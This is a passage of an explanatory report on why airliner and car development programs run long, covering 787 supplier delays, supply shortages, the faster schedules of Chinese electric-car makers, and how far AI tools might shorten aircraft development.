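| April 2008 | Third quarter of 2009 | About 6 | More unfinished work and part shortages |
| December 2008 | First quarter of 2010 | About 6 | A strike and wrongly installed fasteners |

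These four postponements add up to about 21 months. The strike by Boeing's machinists lasted eight weeks, so coordination and workmanship probably caused about 19 months of that delay. The later postponements, which followed faults found in tests, added roughly 18 months. The division is approximate because Boeing gave several reasons for most of the delays.

The late sections also delayed the full test of the joint between wing and fuselage. If the sections had arrived on time, engineers would probably have found the weak joint much earlier, but would still have needed months to repair it.

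To regain control, Boeing sent its own engineers to suppliers and bought some of their operations. In 2008 it bought Vought's half of a South Carolina factory that joined fuselage sections, and in 2009 it bought the other half from Alenia. Also in 2009, it paid $580 million for Vought's neighboring factory and canceled Vought's obligation to repay advances. Jim Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, said in 2011 that the recovery had cost far more than keeping the key technologies closer to home would have, much as Hart-Smith had predicted ten years earlier.

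### Assembly waits for the last part

An assembly line can't start properly until it has every part it needs. If 49 suppliers deliver on time and one does not, the aircraft still waits. If each of n suppliers has the same chance p of being on time, and they do not affect one another, then

chance that everything is on time = pⁿ

Suppose assembly can't start until all 50 suppliers have delivered, and each has a 98 percent chance of being on time, independent of the others. The chance that assembly starts on time is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent.

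| Suppliers | Each 95% reliable | Each 98% reliable | Each 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 36% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 13% | 37% |

For a manufacturer with 50 suppliers to have a 90 percent chance of starting on time, each supplier would need a 99.8 percent chance of delivering on time, which few could promise for a part they have never made.

The length of the delay also grows with the number of suppliers. Suppose each supplier's delivery date is normally distributed, on time on average, with a standard deviation of four weeks. The last of ten deliveries then arrives about six weeks late on average, and the last of 50 about nine weeks late. Simulation could help one supplier finish its design a month sooner, but assembly would start earlier only if that supplier would otherwise have been last.

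The manufacturer can ask for parts early. In the same example, if all 50 suppliers aim to deliver 12 weeks before assembly, the chance that everything arrives in time rises to about 93 percent. But those 12 weeks become part of the planned schedule, and a change during that time may mean reworking parts already shipped.

In practice, one problem can delay several suppliers. Many of the 787's partners needed the same scarce fasteners, and a change in one section could delay its neighbors. If each supplier is still 98 percent reliable but some delays have a common cause, late deliveries tend to happen together, so more aircraft start with every part on time. Suppose an event with a probability of 1.5 percent makes all 50 suppliers late, and other problems occur independently. The chance of an on-time start is then about 76 percent, compared with 36 percent if all delays are independent. If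 the suppliers are always either all on time or all late, the chance is 98 percent.

A shared problem usually makes each supplier less reliable. If a fastener shortage reduces each supplier's chance of delivering on time from 98 to 90 percent, and their remaining problems are independent, the chance that all 50 deliver on time falls to about half of 1 percent. A shared problem is also harder to fix, because the manufacturer has to help many suppliers at once.

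### What shared data did for the A350

When Airbus developed the A350, it set out to avoid repeating the A380's problems. Dassault Systèmes, which makes CATIA, quotes Antoine Scotto, who ran Airbus's digital design system for the program. On earlier aircraft, he said, each site had its own digital mock-up and everyone worked separately. On the A350, up to 4,000 people connected to one shared system each day, and 85 percent of them worked for suppliers.

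Mobility Engineering Technology reports that the factories could see design changes immediately and prepare their tools sooner. Airbus also adopted a new way of designing the harnesses. The magazine repeats a claim, which seems to come from the software vendor, that these methods reduced the assembly process by 30 percent, but it does not explain how the reduction was measured.

The A350 had no wiring crisis like the A380's, but it was still about 18 months late, which Fehrm and colleagues round to two years. In November 2011 Airbus postponed entry into service because parts were late and it wanted the sections to be more complete before it joined them. In July 2012 it added about three months because of problems with automatic wing drilling. A shared mock-up that shows where the holes should be does not prevent this kind of problem.

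In October 2006, two months before it launched the redesigned A350, Airbus announced that it would shorten its development times by two years, but the A350 took 15 months longer to develop than the A380. The new methods may still have helped, since the A350 had far more carbon fiber in its structure and Airbus planned to have outside companies make half of its structural parts instead of the usual 30 percent. Waiting for complete sections also delayed the start of assembly but probably prevented more work later.

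The 787 and the A350 were both late despite having shared design data, so shared data is not enough to keep a program on schedule. Whether a program needs it depends on how the company works. Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s with paper drawings and physical mock-ups, without shared digital data. A physical mock-up is a common reference because everyone's parts have to fit into it. Once a manufacturer replaces it with a digital mock-up and lets several sites design connected parts at the same time, the sites need compatible and current data. They also need to know which work is finished, and someone needs the authority to settle conflicts between them.

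### Supply shortages in 2025 and 2026

Suppliers still delay aircraft that manufacturers finished designing years ago. In October 2025, the airline trade association IATA and the consulting firm Oliver Wyman estimated that supply problems would cost airlines more than $11 billion that year, including extra fuel and maintenance for the older aircraft they had to keep flying. Airlines were waiting for more than 17,000 aircraft in 2024, compared with about 13,000 in a typical year of the 2010s.

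At the end of June 2025, Airbus had 60 aircraft that were complete except for their engines. That December it found that a supplier had made some A320 fuselage panels the wrong thickness, and it cut its delivery target for the year from about 820 aircraft to about 790. In February 2026 Airbus said that Pratt & Whitney had not committed to supplying all the engines Airbus had ordered. Airbus had planned to build 75 A320-family aircraft a month in 2027, but now expected to build between 70 and 75 a month by the end of that year.

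Cabin equipment can delay an aircraft too. Lufthansa's new 787s were delayed for months because regulators had not yet approved their business-class seats. When the first one entered service in 2025, the airline could sell only four of the plane's 28 business-class seats.

These shortages mainly limit production, so they don't explain why the A380 or the 787 took so long to develop. They could still slow development of the next new airliner, because its test aircraft would need parts and engineers from many of the same companies.

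Boeing has reversed more of its outsourcing. In December 2025 it bought most of Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the 737's fuselage and the 787's nose, and Airbus took over Spirit factories that made parts for Airbus aircraft. Much of Spirit had been part of Boeing until Boeing sold it in 2005.

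## Why some car makers develop cars in half the time

Some car makers develop a car in about half the time that others need, although all of them can buy similar simulation software, often from the same vendors. China's new electric-car companies take roughly two years, while established car makers usually take three to five. Simulation explains part of the gap, because the faster companies use it for more of their testing. They also reuse more parts, work on more tasks at once, make decisions sooner, and postpone or skip some work that slower companies finish before the first sale.

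### How large the gap is

McKinsey's *Automotive product development*, published in August 2025, compared China's new electric-car makers with other car companies. The newcomers took roughly 24 months from concept to launch, while the others took 40 to 50 months or longer. In a related chart, McKinsey called its timelines "directional", so they are closer to informed estimates than to averages from a defined sample of projects.

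Two other consulting firms found a similar gap. AlixPartners put development at 20 months for Chinese car makers and 40 for the whole industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China to Account for One-Third of Global Car Market by 2030*. TechNode's *Global automakers must be agile in China over next five years* (2025) later reported the same 20 months for Chinese electric-car startups. A Roland Berger slide gives wider ranges. McKinsey also studied electric-car platforms (the battery, motors, chassis, electronics and software that several models share) in *Automotive R&D charging ahead in EV platform development*.

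| Source | Newer electric-car makers | Established car makers | End of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025 | About 24 months | 40 to 50 months or more | Launch |
| McKinsey, platform study | 21 to 28 months | Often 36 to 48 months | Start of production |
| AlixPartners | 20 months | 40 months | Launch |
| Roland Berger | 24 to 40 months | 48 to 60 months | End of the development process |

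All three firms sell advice to car makers and may have relied on some of the same company announcements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent measurements would be.

The baseline for comparison is also uncertain. GM said in the early 2000s that it normally took 24 months to develop a car, yet in 2026 it was trying to cut development from four or five years to about two. GM may have slowed down, but it probably also counts more of the early work now. Similar differences in what companies count may explain some of the gap between Chinese car makers and the rest.

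Chinese companies replace their models more often. AlixPartners found that Chinese-brand electric and plug-in hybrid models on sale in China were 1.6 years old on average, compared with 5.4 years for foreign brands. A record 167 new models came out in China in 2025, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). These figures don't show how long each project took, because a company can launch cars often by running many slow projects at once.

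### Where the months come from

McKinsey estimated how much time each of the faster companies' practices can save, using company announcements, outside data and interviews with industry experts.

| Practice | Months saved |
|---|---|
| Fewer models, simpler designs and carried-over parts | 1 to 3 |
| More efficient testing, much of it virtual | 9 to 11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware | 3 to 10 |
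| Faster and earlier tooling | 1 to 4 |
| Making more parts in-house and involving suppliers early | 3 to 4 |
| Quicker decisions and closer project management | 1 to 3 |

The savings total 18 to 35 months, but McKinsey reported a gap of 16 to 26 months, so some of the savings probably overlap. Testing accounts for the largest saving. If every practice saves the midpoint of its range, testing contributes 10 of the 26.5 months, or 38 percent. Its share could be anywhere from 27 to 55 percent, depending on where each saving falls in its range.

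AlixPartners (2025) reached a similar figure from its work with clients, estimating that AI-driven design and testing could cut up to eight months from a typical five-year program and close about a third of the gap to the leading Chinese companies. That implies a gap of about 24 months and a Chinese development time of about 36 months. AlixPartners reports 20 months elsewhere, so it must have counted differently in the two cases.

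McKinsey's *Racing to EV production* divides the same timelines into stages, and the result does not fit the table of practices very well.

| Stage | New electric-car maker | Mass-market car maker | Premium car maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styling and design validation | 10 months | 28 months | 23 months |
| Engineering, tooling and testing | 5 months | 7 months | 21 months |
| Preparing for production | 9 months | 10 months | 9 months |
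| Total | 24 months | 45 months | 53 months |

The mass-market company takes 21 months longer than the newcomer, and 18 of those months come in the first stage. Engineering, tooling and testing account for only two. More efficient testing could save nine to 11 months only if much of the testing happens during design validation. Five months is very short for tooling, since Alexander estimated that press tools alone take two or three years. The newcomers must start making tools during the first stage, make them much faster, or reuse existing ones.

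The last stage, moving from digital models to physical production, takes nearly the same time everywhere. Nissan's finance chief, Jérémie Papin, said it involves about 12 months of "incompressible time", according to TechSpot's summary of a Financial Times report. If 12 months of a four-year program are fixed, a company that wants to finish in two years has to shrink the other 36 months to 12.

Reusing parts saves time because engineers have already tested them. Chris Theodore, then a vice president at Ford, told WardsAuto that a car with 200 major components and 200 major production processes has 40,000 combinations to get right. If engineers reuse 60 percent of both, 14,400 combinations are familiar and 25,600 involve a new component or process. Zeekr, a Chinese premium brand, uses AI to search 20 years of its parent company's designs for parts that would fit a new car.

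The faster companies also design the car, test it, make the tools and prepare the factory at the same time. A Zeekr vice president said the old step-by-step process would double or triple development time, according to *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*, a Reuters investigation reprinted by Mwanaspoti. In *How Chinese car companies are forcing faster development times* (Gibbs, 2022), an executive who had worked in China described a large change to a car that Western engineers thought would take 24 months. Their Chinese colleagues thought they could do it in six by testing different elements in parallel, an optimism the executive attributed partly to naivety.

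These parallel tasks can conflict, so at the companies McKinsey studied, four or five executives meet several times a week and settle the conflicts on the spot. Car makers that make more of their own parts also have fewer outside firms to negotiate with. BYD, China's largest car maker, makes 75 percent of the parts in its Seal sedan, compared with 46 percent for Tesla's Model 3 and 35 percent for Volkswagen's ID.3.

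### Simulated tests and skipped tests

According to McKinsey, Chinese car makers do 65 percent of their testing with simulation and virtual prototypes, compared with 40 to 50 percent elsewhere. If both groups ran the same total number of tests, the Chinese companies would run 30 to 42 percent fewer physical tests. McKinsey thinks full use of virtual testing can halve the number of physical prototypes.

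Zeekr's engineers in Sweden plug real components into a computer that simulates the rest of the car. They can check a turn signal in half an hour, while brakes and suspension take several days.

However, the two groups don't do the same amount of testing. AlixPartners found that Chinese electric-car makers drive about 600,000 kilometers in durability tests, compared with about 3 million for foreign brands. A company with 20 test cars that each cover 500 kilometers a day would need 300 days to drive 3 million kilometers but only 60 to drive 600,000. Driving the shorter distance would save eight months, nearly as much as McKinsey's whole estimate for testing, without any improvement in simulation.

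Some of the extra driving may have little value. A former Volkswagen supplier told Reuters that after he changed the color of the trees in a navigation display, the rules required 75,000 kilometers of road tests because the car was for three markets. McKinsey's platform study found that established companies often keep tests because of past incidents or lawsuits, although current regulations do not require them. A company can therefore drop some tests with little risk, but it may not know in advance which ones.

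Toyota saw the difference when it developed an electric sedan with BYD. Toyota typically builds six versions of a prototype and rarely makes large changes after fixing the specifications. BYD changed parts late in development, which surprised Toyota's engineers. They admired the speed but worried about long-term reliability, and one employee said Toyota would adopt few of BYD's methods.

### Established car makers that became faster

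In the early 2000s, many people in the car industry already thought that organization was holding them back more than software. The Center for Automotive Research, then part of the University of Michigan, interviewed industry people about rework in early vehicle design. The interviewers deliberately steered the conversation toward software tools, but people kept returning to layers of management and the need for a few very experienced employees. The companies had bought many of the tools by then, so the answers show what people thought would help next, not that the tools had been useless.

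Ford's Maverick pickup is a later example. In a 2021 earnings call transcribed by MarketBeat, chief executive Jim Farley said Ford had cut 20 months from the truck's development. Gibbs gives three and a half years as the normal time, which would leave 22 months for the Maverick. Farley said the cut had required executives to give up their usual six months of "hand wringing" over the styling, so quicker styling decisions directly explain at most about a third of it. The truck also shares its platform with other Ford models, so its engineers had less to design.

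#### GM's electric Hummer

In March 2019 GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, asked how long an electric Hummer would take. The chief engineer, Josh Tavel, said four years, and she asked for 2021. According to BloombergQuint's *GM’s $27 Billion Electric Bet Begins With Bad-Boy Hummer Truck*, Tavel put together a small team, limited its daily meeting to an hour and required every decision within 24 hours. GM also spent 63 percent less on prototype cars and parts by relying on computer engineering.

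GM approved the Hummer EV project in April 2019. Eighteen months later the team was only just building its first test vehicle, its engineers told Green Car Reports (*GM hasn't developed the Hummer EV yet*). The first customer received a truck in December 2021 (*GM developed the GMC Hummer EV in record time*, Green Car Reports). The time from approval to delivery was 32 months, a third less than the usual four years.

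Other accounts make the project look faster. InsideEVs reported that it took two years, 117 weeks less than a typical program, while Good Morning America reported that it took 117 weeks in total. Good Morning America's version is more plausible because 117 weeks is about 27 months, close to the "just over two years" that GM had asked for. Cutting 117 weeks from a four-year program would leave only 21 months.

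Simulation helped the team work for a year and a half without a complete vehicle. But GM had already developed the battery and motors separately, and the team worked long hours and many weekends, which a GM manager admitted was "not sustainable". Tools also took time, and engineers often wait up to 11 months for them, according to CCStartup's *Hummer EV* (2021).

#### GM in 2026

In June 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum credited AI and simulation with halving the Hummer's development time. The article, reproduced in AI Nexus Daily's *General Motors Is Cutting Its Development Cycles in Half*, explains how GM now uses simulation to calibrate cars, or tune the software that controls the brakes, steering, motors and suspension. Engineers used to spend months doing this on prototypes. GM can now run a simulated car through thousands of situations before building a real one.

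As early as 2010, *Virtual Powertrain Calibration at GM Becomes a Reality* described how GM's engineers could calibrate engine and transmission controls on a desktop computer without a vehicle. GM's current system covers much more of the car, and designers, engineers and factory planners can work with the same model at the same time. GM called this a change in how it operates, "bigger than any one AI tool", and said physical testing remained essential. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, told IEEE Spectrum that the company had not yet reached its two-year goal across its range.

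The time savings can be uneven, as with the battery for GM's next electric cars. GM simulated more than 300,000 designs and went from the first concept for the battery pack to formal approval in one month, Lichtenberg reported in *GM simulated 300,000 EV battery designs* (October 2026). But volume production will not begin until 2028. GM still has to make the cells at a $900 million development center and prove that they last, because earlier batteries with this chemistry wore out quickly.

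#### Renault, Volkswagen and Nissan

Some established car makers have become faster by working in China. Renault developed its electric Twingo at a Shanghai research center in 21 months. It bought about 45 percent of the parts in China, where suppliers could deliver prototypes almost immediately. Renault's factory in Slovenia began setting up the assembly line before the final prototypes were finished. The company expects its next small car, the Dacia Hipster, to take 16 months.

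Volkswagen works with the Chinese car maker Xpeng and has cut development times in China by about 30 percent. A cut of that size would shorten a four-year program to a little under three years. Nissan and its partner Dongfeng got the N7 sedan into production in about two years.

These companies had access to simulation before they worked with Chinese partners, so the software alone can't explain the improvement. But they changed suppliers, staff, parts and procedures at the same time, which makes it impossible to tell from these cases how much each change contributed.

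### Working hours, state support and unfinished software

Employees at Chinese car makers often work six 12-hour days a week, according to an executive at Chery, China's largest car exporter. That is 72 hours, compared with 40 in a standard Western week. At those rates, an employee in China works as many hours in 24 months as a Western employee does in 43. In theory, longer hours could account for the entire gap in development time.

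In practice, long working hours explain less of the difference, because tired people do less per hour, some tasks depend on machines and test tracks, and not everyone works such long weeks. McKinsey includes working hours in its comparison of labor costs but leaves them out of its list of time savings, so some of the months it credits to better methods may come from longer days. Zeekr also gains time by having its engineers in China hand work to colleagues in Sweden at the end of the day, which allows up to 20 hours of continuous development.

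The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, estimates that the Chinese state has spent at least $230 billion on electric cars since 2009, according to TTNews' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark*. The money helped build a dense network of suppliers and kept unprofitable companies in business, so it probably helped Chinese car makers indirectly to develop cars faster. McKinsey's platform study found that new American electric-car makers can develop cars about as fast, which suggests that Chinese wages and subsidies are not essential. The American record is mixed, though. Tesla planned to deliver its Cybertruck in late 2021 but did not do so until November 2023.

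The cars being compared may not be equally new. BYD has launched more than 40 all-new vehicles since 2020, and many of them share platforms and standard parts. Electric cars also have fewer mechanical parts than gasoline cars. McKinsey's platform study is meant to compare similar projects, but it gives 21 to 28 months for a whole platform and 24 months for a model. A model built on an existing platform should take less time than a whole platform, so at least one of these figures probably includes both kinds of project.

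Software can also let car makers leave some work until after the sale, when it no longer counts as development time. McKinsey estimates that companies save three to ten months by developing software separately and updating it after the sale. A Leapmotor car once braked and swerved for no reason on a German autobahn. The driver, who ran the company's German business, emailed the engineers in China, and they sent a software fix while he was in a meeting. A European car maker would have needed weeks. But a slower company might have found the fault before selling the car, and the repair would then have counted as development time.

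### Quality and safety

Evidence on crash safety is reassuring. Chinese models have repeatedly earned five stars from Euro NCAP, and one of its directors told Reuters that their quality was better than other brands'. S&P Global reports that Chinese companies make some changes within weeks or months of a crash test, while other companies might wait for the next version of the car.

Durability is a bigger concern. In October 2025 the research firm J.D. Power found that the dependability of cars sold in China had fallen for the second year running, and that the best Japanese and American joint ventures did better than local brands. It blamed inadequate validation during development and pressure to cut costs. Chinese brands had nearly caught up in the number of faults owners find soon after buying a car. Cutting long durability tests would probably produce this pattern, but cheaper parts could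 too. It is too early to know how the newest models will age.

Several recent faults fit the same concern. In February 2026 the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20 asked the car to turn off a reading light, and it turned off the headlights instead. The car hit a roadside barrier, but nobody was hurt. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7 sedans because their driver assistance might not recognize a hazard or warn the driver in extreme situations. The following month Li Auto recalled more than 11,000 vans because their coolant could corrode parts of the battery system. Such corrosion is slow, so longer testing would have been more likely to reveal it.

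Recalls alone do not prove that fast development is unsafe. Ford issued more US recalls in 2025 than any car maker had in any previous year, and many were for cars it had developed on traditional schedules. The number of recalls also depends on how strict the regulator is and how many models a company sells.

Chinese regulators have nevertheless tightened the rules. In April 2025, after a crash involving an SU7 killed three people, the industry ministry told car makers to stop testing driver-assistance software on customers and to get approval before sending updates. Regulators also tried to end the price war, which they feared would lead companies to cut corners on safety. New battery safety standards took effect in July 2026. Caixin's *New energy products absorb Chinese power as multinational automakers mount a counteroffensive* (2025) predicted that stricter rules would favor foreign companies.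 These measures may make Chinese development programs somewhat longer.

### Why airliner manufacturers cannot copy the method

Airliner manufacturers already use parts of the faster car makers' approach, such as overlapping stages and shared digital models, and they could probably make some decisions faster. But several of the largest time savings depend on conditions they don't have.

Chinese car makers gain much of their speed by overlapping development stages and starting production before validation is complete, according to John Paul MacDuffie, a professor at the Wharton School. If a test then reveals a fault, the car maker may have to repair thousands of cheap vehicles, often with a software update. An airliner costs more than $100 million, and one structural repair can keep it in the factory for months. Airbus and Boeing have both had to rework aircraft they built before testing was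 complete.

Certification also prevents an aircraft manufacturer from finishing safety-critical software after the sale, and later updates need approval too. Leapmotor fixed its braking fault during a meeting, whereas the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. The slower process is reasonable because an airliner can't stop mid-flight when something fails.

Chinese car makers can also risk launching a car that customers dislike. Chery's chief engineer for international brands said that if customers hated one of its models, the company would replace it with a completely different one in under two years. An airliner manufacturer may have to keep a wing design for decades.

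Car makers also get far more practice than airliner makers. BYD's engineers can apply what they learn on one car to the next within months, while an aerospace engineer may work on only two or three all-new airliners in a career.

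## What this history implies for speedups from AI

Computers made airflow analysis thousands of times faster, yet airliners did not enter service sooner. AI could have as little effect on development time if companies used it only to analyze designs. But by late 2026, engineers were also using it to write software, draft documents and process records, work that simulation had hardly affected. AI could save more time than simulation did, though tooling, physical testing and regulatory review still limit the savings.

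### What engineers use AI for

A surrogate model is a machine-learned model that quickly approximates the results of simulations or tests. To make one for airflow, engineers run CFD on hundreds or thousands of shapes and train a neural network to predict each result from the shape. The network can then estimate the pressure on a similar new shape in seconds, while CFD may take hours.

Engineers also use AI to generate designs. GE Aerospace said AI could cut the time for early engine design studies from weeks or months to seconds, according to Assembly Magazine. The software produces preliminary layouts, which engineers review and refine.

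AI agents are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The American startup JetZero is using them to design a blended wing body, an aircraft whose wide fuselage merges into its wings. Changing the wing of such an aircraft also changes the fuselage, so engineers traditionally spend a long time updating the computer model after each revision. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *BWB and AI* reprints the journalist Graham Warwick's article on a demonstration by JetZero with the software company nTop and the chipmaker Nvidia. The agents choose design values, use nTop's software to rebuild the whole shape, and send it for airflow analysis. One engineer can set up dozens of variants in the evening and compare the results the next morning. The agents follow rules supplied by Norm Princen, formerly Boeing's chief engineer for this type of aircraft.

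Other companies and the US Air Force have reported savings on work that has little to do with analysis.

| User | Task | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetZero | Getting performance data on early designs | Months | Days |
| Boeing | Some software development | Days | Moments |
| US Air Force | Drafting flight-test documents | Weeks | Minutes |
| GE Aerospace | Entering data from part inspections | 8 hours | 30 minutes |

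The figures for Boeing come from its *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025), which describes a coding assistant, one of more than 70 generative AI applications at the company. The information on flight-test documents comes from Edwards Air Force Base's *From weeks to minutes* (2026), and GE Aerospace published its own figure.

All of these organizations were describing tools they had bought or built, and each figure covers a single task. Engineers also have to check what the AI produces, which can take longer than producing it. In November 2026 the French company Beyond Aero, which is developing a hydrogen-electric aircraft, unveiled its own agent system, according to Corporate Jet Investor's *Beyond Aero using agentic AI to speed aircraft development* (2026). No manufacturer has yet taken a large airliner from launch to service with tools like these.

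### How accurate surrogate models are

Surrogate models work well on designs that resemble their training data. Thuerey, Weißenow, Prantl and colleagues trained a network on simulated flow around airfoils, the cross-sections of wings (*Deep Learning Methods for Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes Simulations of Airfoil Flows*, 2020). Its average error in pressure and velocity was less than 3 percent on airfoils excluded from training, but these came from the same collection as the training examples.

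In *Transolver*, Wu, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a harder test by training their model on one range of conditions and testing it on airfoils at angles or air speeds outside that range.

| Test conditions | Average error in lift | Rank correlation with the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training range | 10% | 0.998 |
| Unfamiliar angles | 15% | 0.995 |
| Unfamiliar air speeds | 30% | 0.990 |

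The rank correlation measures how well the model ranked the cases by lift, with 1 meaning a perfect match. It stayed close to 1 even when the error tripled. Such a model could help an engineer choose the best 20 of 1,000 shapes, but it could not establish an aircraft's stall speed. The test also changed only the conditions. A blended wing body differs from an ordinary airliner much more than one airfoil differs from another, so the errors could be larger.

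A surrogate model also inherits the faults of its training data. If engineers train it on RANS simulations, which are unreliable near the stall, its predictions will be fast but will contain the same errors. To correct those errors, engineers need better simulations or physical tests, which take time.

Some published speedups are too high because researchers compared their models with slow versions of conventional methods. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 articles that reported beating a standard method for fluid problems. They found that 60 of the articles, or 79 percent, had used a weak baseline.

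Creating the training data also takes time. If training takes 1,000 CFD runs, a team examining 200 shapes would finish sooner by running CFD on all of them, but a team examining 50,000 would need far fewer CFD runs with a surrogate model. Surrogate models help most when a company explores many similar designs or reuses the same model on several projects.

### The argument that AI will change little

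The history of simulation suggests a pessimistic argument that AI will barely change development times. AI mainly speeds up analysis, which is rarely on the critical path. When it is, companies use the saved time to design more complex products.

Companies are adopting AI tools that write code and documents as well as speed up analysis. The claim that AI mainly speeds up analysis was reasonable when surrogate models were its main use in engineering, but it is no longer true of these tools. Faster analysis may still account for most of the time AI saves in the development schedule, since nobody has measured how much other work AI has taken off an airliner's critical path.

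There is stronger evidence, at least for airliners, that analysis is rarely on the critical path. In the timeline rebuilt from Spitz and colleagues' figures, savings in wind-tunnel work and flight testing could shorten the 73-month program by only 19 months, because tooling would then determine the finish date. Car makers have more to gain, up to eight months by AlixPartners' estimate, because they can replace more physical tests without waiting for a regulator.

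Companies tend to use the time they save to take on more complexity. JetZero's chief executive, Tom O'Leary, told Warwick that faster tools would let the company go "deeper, faster but also go broader, faster", and that it was running a million conceptual designs. GM simulated more than 300,000 battery designs. In both cases engineers used at least part of the gain to examine more options. That may produce a better aircraft or battery, but it shortens the schedule by less.

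In Aerospace America's *Performance productivity and the potential cost of artificial intelligence*, a speaker named Elving drew the same lesson from the past 40 years: "we don't do anything faster because we have focused on complexity." Elving argued that this should now change, because current aircraft have already achieved most of the available efficiency gains and customers face a backlog of several years. If she is right, manufacturers could use AI to shorten development rather than to take on more complexity. However, the backlog gives them more reason to speed up production of existing aircraft than the design of new ones.

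Even if analysis stays AI's main use and companies use half the time saved to add complexity, AI could still shorten development. If it made the usable 26 percent of a 73-month program ten times as fast, the program would be 0.26 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 73, or about 8.5 months, shorter. That 12 percent cut would be worth a great deal to a manufacturer.

### Paperwork, software and coordination

The pessimistic argument applies more to simulation than to AI agents, because agents can also do some of engineering's office work, including work on the hundreds of documents needed for certification. Engineers have to link each requirement to a part of the design and to evidence that the design meets it. When the design changes, they must find every link the change affects. An agent that can read all the documents could do much of this searching in minutes.

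Much of this work can remain near the end of a program, as it did in Boeing's latest certifications. According to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026), the company still had to finish safety analyses and other deliverables in July 2026. In Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don't see* (2026), engineers describe a safety analysis, written from scratch, of the system that warns 737-10 pilots of a stall. Boeing had agreed to update such analyses even for systems unchanged from earlier models. Once flight tests are finished, writing any remaining documents like these is on the critical path.

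Getting a document right before submitting it can save more time than drafting it quickly. In the earlier example, the manufacturer revised a safety assessment twice. Approval took 34 weeks, including 18 for the FAA's reviews. If AI shortens each revision from eight weeks to one, approval still takes 20 weeks. If AI instead finds the gaps before the manufacturer submits the first version, approval takes six weeks.

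Agents could also reduce the delays caused by design changes. In de Weck's computer model, changes extended a project from about 42 months to 70. If agents found the consequences of each change early enough to avoid half of that delay, the project would take 56 months. Avoiding half is an optimistic assumption, but faster CFD would not reduce this delay.

AI has already saved calendar time in engine maintenance. GE Aerospace uses it to predict, months ahead, which parts an engine will need during a visit to the repair shop. The company says this cuts the visit by five to seven days. The saving comes from shorter waits for parts rather than faster work by mechanics. Missing parts delay a new airliner much more, but its suppliers have no repair history from which to predict problems.

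Some coordination problems would be harder for an agent to solve. Software that compared the A380's designs every night could have found many wires that were too short for their new routes, but it could not have found a bracket misplaced in the digital mock-up unless someone had measured the real aircraft. Better software also would not make a supplier admit that it was late if it had a contractual reason not to.

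An AI agent that writes documents faster can still repeat a bad assumption, such as Boeing's belief that pilots would quickly recognize an MCAS fault. An agent might have noticed that Boeing's simulator tests left out a sensor failure, but if nobody had asked it to question the assumption, it might have written a more polished version of the same assessment.

### A seven-year program with AI

How much time AI could save depends on which work it affects. The table illustrates this with an 84-month airliner program, divided into stages much like those in Leeham News's series on faster aircraft development. The months are illustrative assumptions and include only work on the critical path, so a stage may last longer than the table shows.

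| Stage | Analysis | Documents, software and coordination | Physical work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product definition | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| Detailed design | 5 | 13 | 0 | 18 |
| Tooling, parts and first assembly | 1 | 5 | 18 | 24 |
| Flight testing and certification | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Preparation for service | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total months | 16 | 32 | 36 | 84 |

Suppose AI makes analysis ten times as fast, but makes documents, software and coordination only twice as fast because people still have to check the work, negotiate and decide. Suppose it also makes physical work one and a half times as fast, about what a factory would gain by using robots to run three shifts a day instead of two.

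| What AI speeds up | Length of program | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 months | – |
| Analysis | 70 months | 17% |
| Analysis, documents, software and coordination | 54 months | 36% |
| All of these and physical work | 42 months | 50% |

Doubling the speed of office work saves 16 months, slightly more than making analysis ten times as fast, because the program contains twice as much office work as analysis. The doubling is also the least certain assumption. If engineers spend so long checking AI's work that office work becomes only 25 percent faster, the program takes 63 months instead of 54. Even if AI did all the analysis and office work instantly, 36 months of physical work would remain.

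The critical path could also move to the engine. Suppose a new engine is certified 60 months after the aircraft's launch, following 8 months of analysis, 12 of office work and 40 of building and testing. Preparation for service can begin only once the engine is certified. In the original plan, the engine has 18 months to spare. If AI speeds up everything except the engine's physical work, perhaps because its test stands already run day and night, the engine is certified after about 47 months. The whole program then takes about 50 months instead of 42.

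Leeham News reported in its February 2026 article on AI and the program plan that development times had doubled. To undo that, AI would have to cut the 84 months to 42. In the example, faster analysis achieves about a third of that cut, and faster office work brings the total to almost three-quarters. Returning to the old pace also requires faster tooling, assembly and testing, and engine development that keeps pace with the rest of the program.

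These results apply to a program that goes according to plan. A 40-month delay like the 787's would cancel all 30 months saved on analysis and office work. AI might prevent some such delays by finding faults and late suppliers sooner. But a manufacturer that promised an aircraft in 54 months because of AI would have less time to recover when something went wrong. Boeing had a similar problem with the 787, which it planned to develop in about 50 months.

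### Whether regulators are ready

If manufacturers use AI to produce evidence faster, regulators need to review it faster too. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 documents a month and the regulator reviews 100. If AI lets manufacturers submit 150, the regulator has 600 waiting after a year, and each new document waits six months before anyone reads it.

An April 2026 ePlane article, which appears in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *TC process merits faster processing; AI can help with speed*, describes the FAA as falling behind. Boeing, Airbus and the large engine makers were using AI to speed up development, while the FAA still depended on spreadsheets and paper files. Staff cuts had made the problem worse. Besides Boeing's well-known delays, the article mentions Israel Aerospace Industries' conversion of 777 passenger aircraft into freighters, which was two years late.

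The article calls the FAA's old tools a core issue but also blames licensing disputes and the companies' own engineering problems. It does not estimate how much delay each caused. JDA, an aviation consultancy, adds that the number of applications has risen sharply and that the FAA does not publish an average certification delay. Better software at the FAA would probably shorten delays, but nobody knows by how many months.

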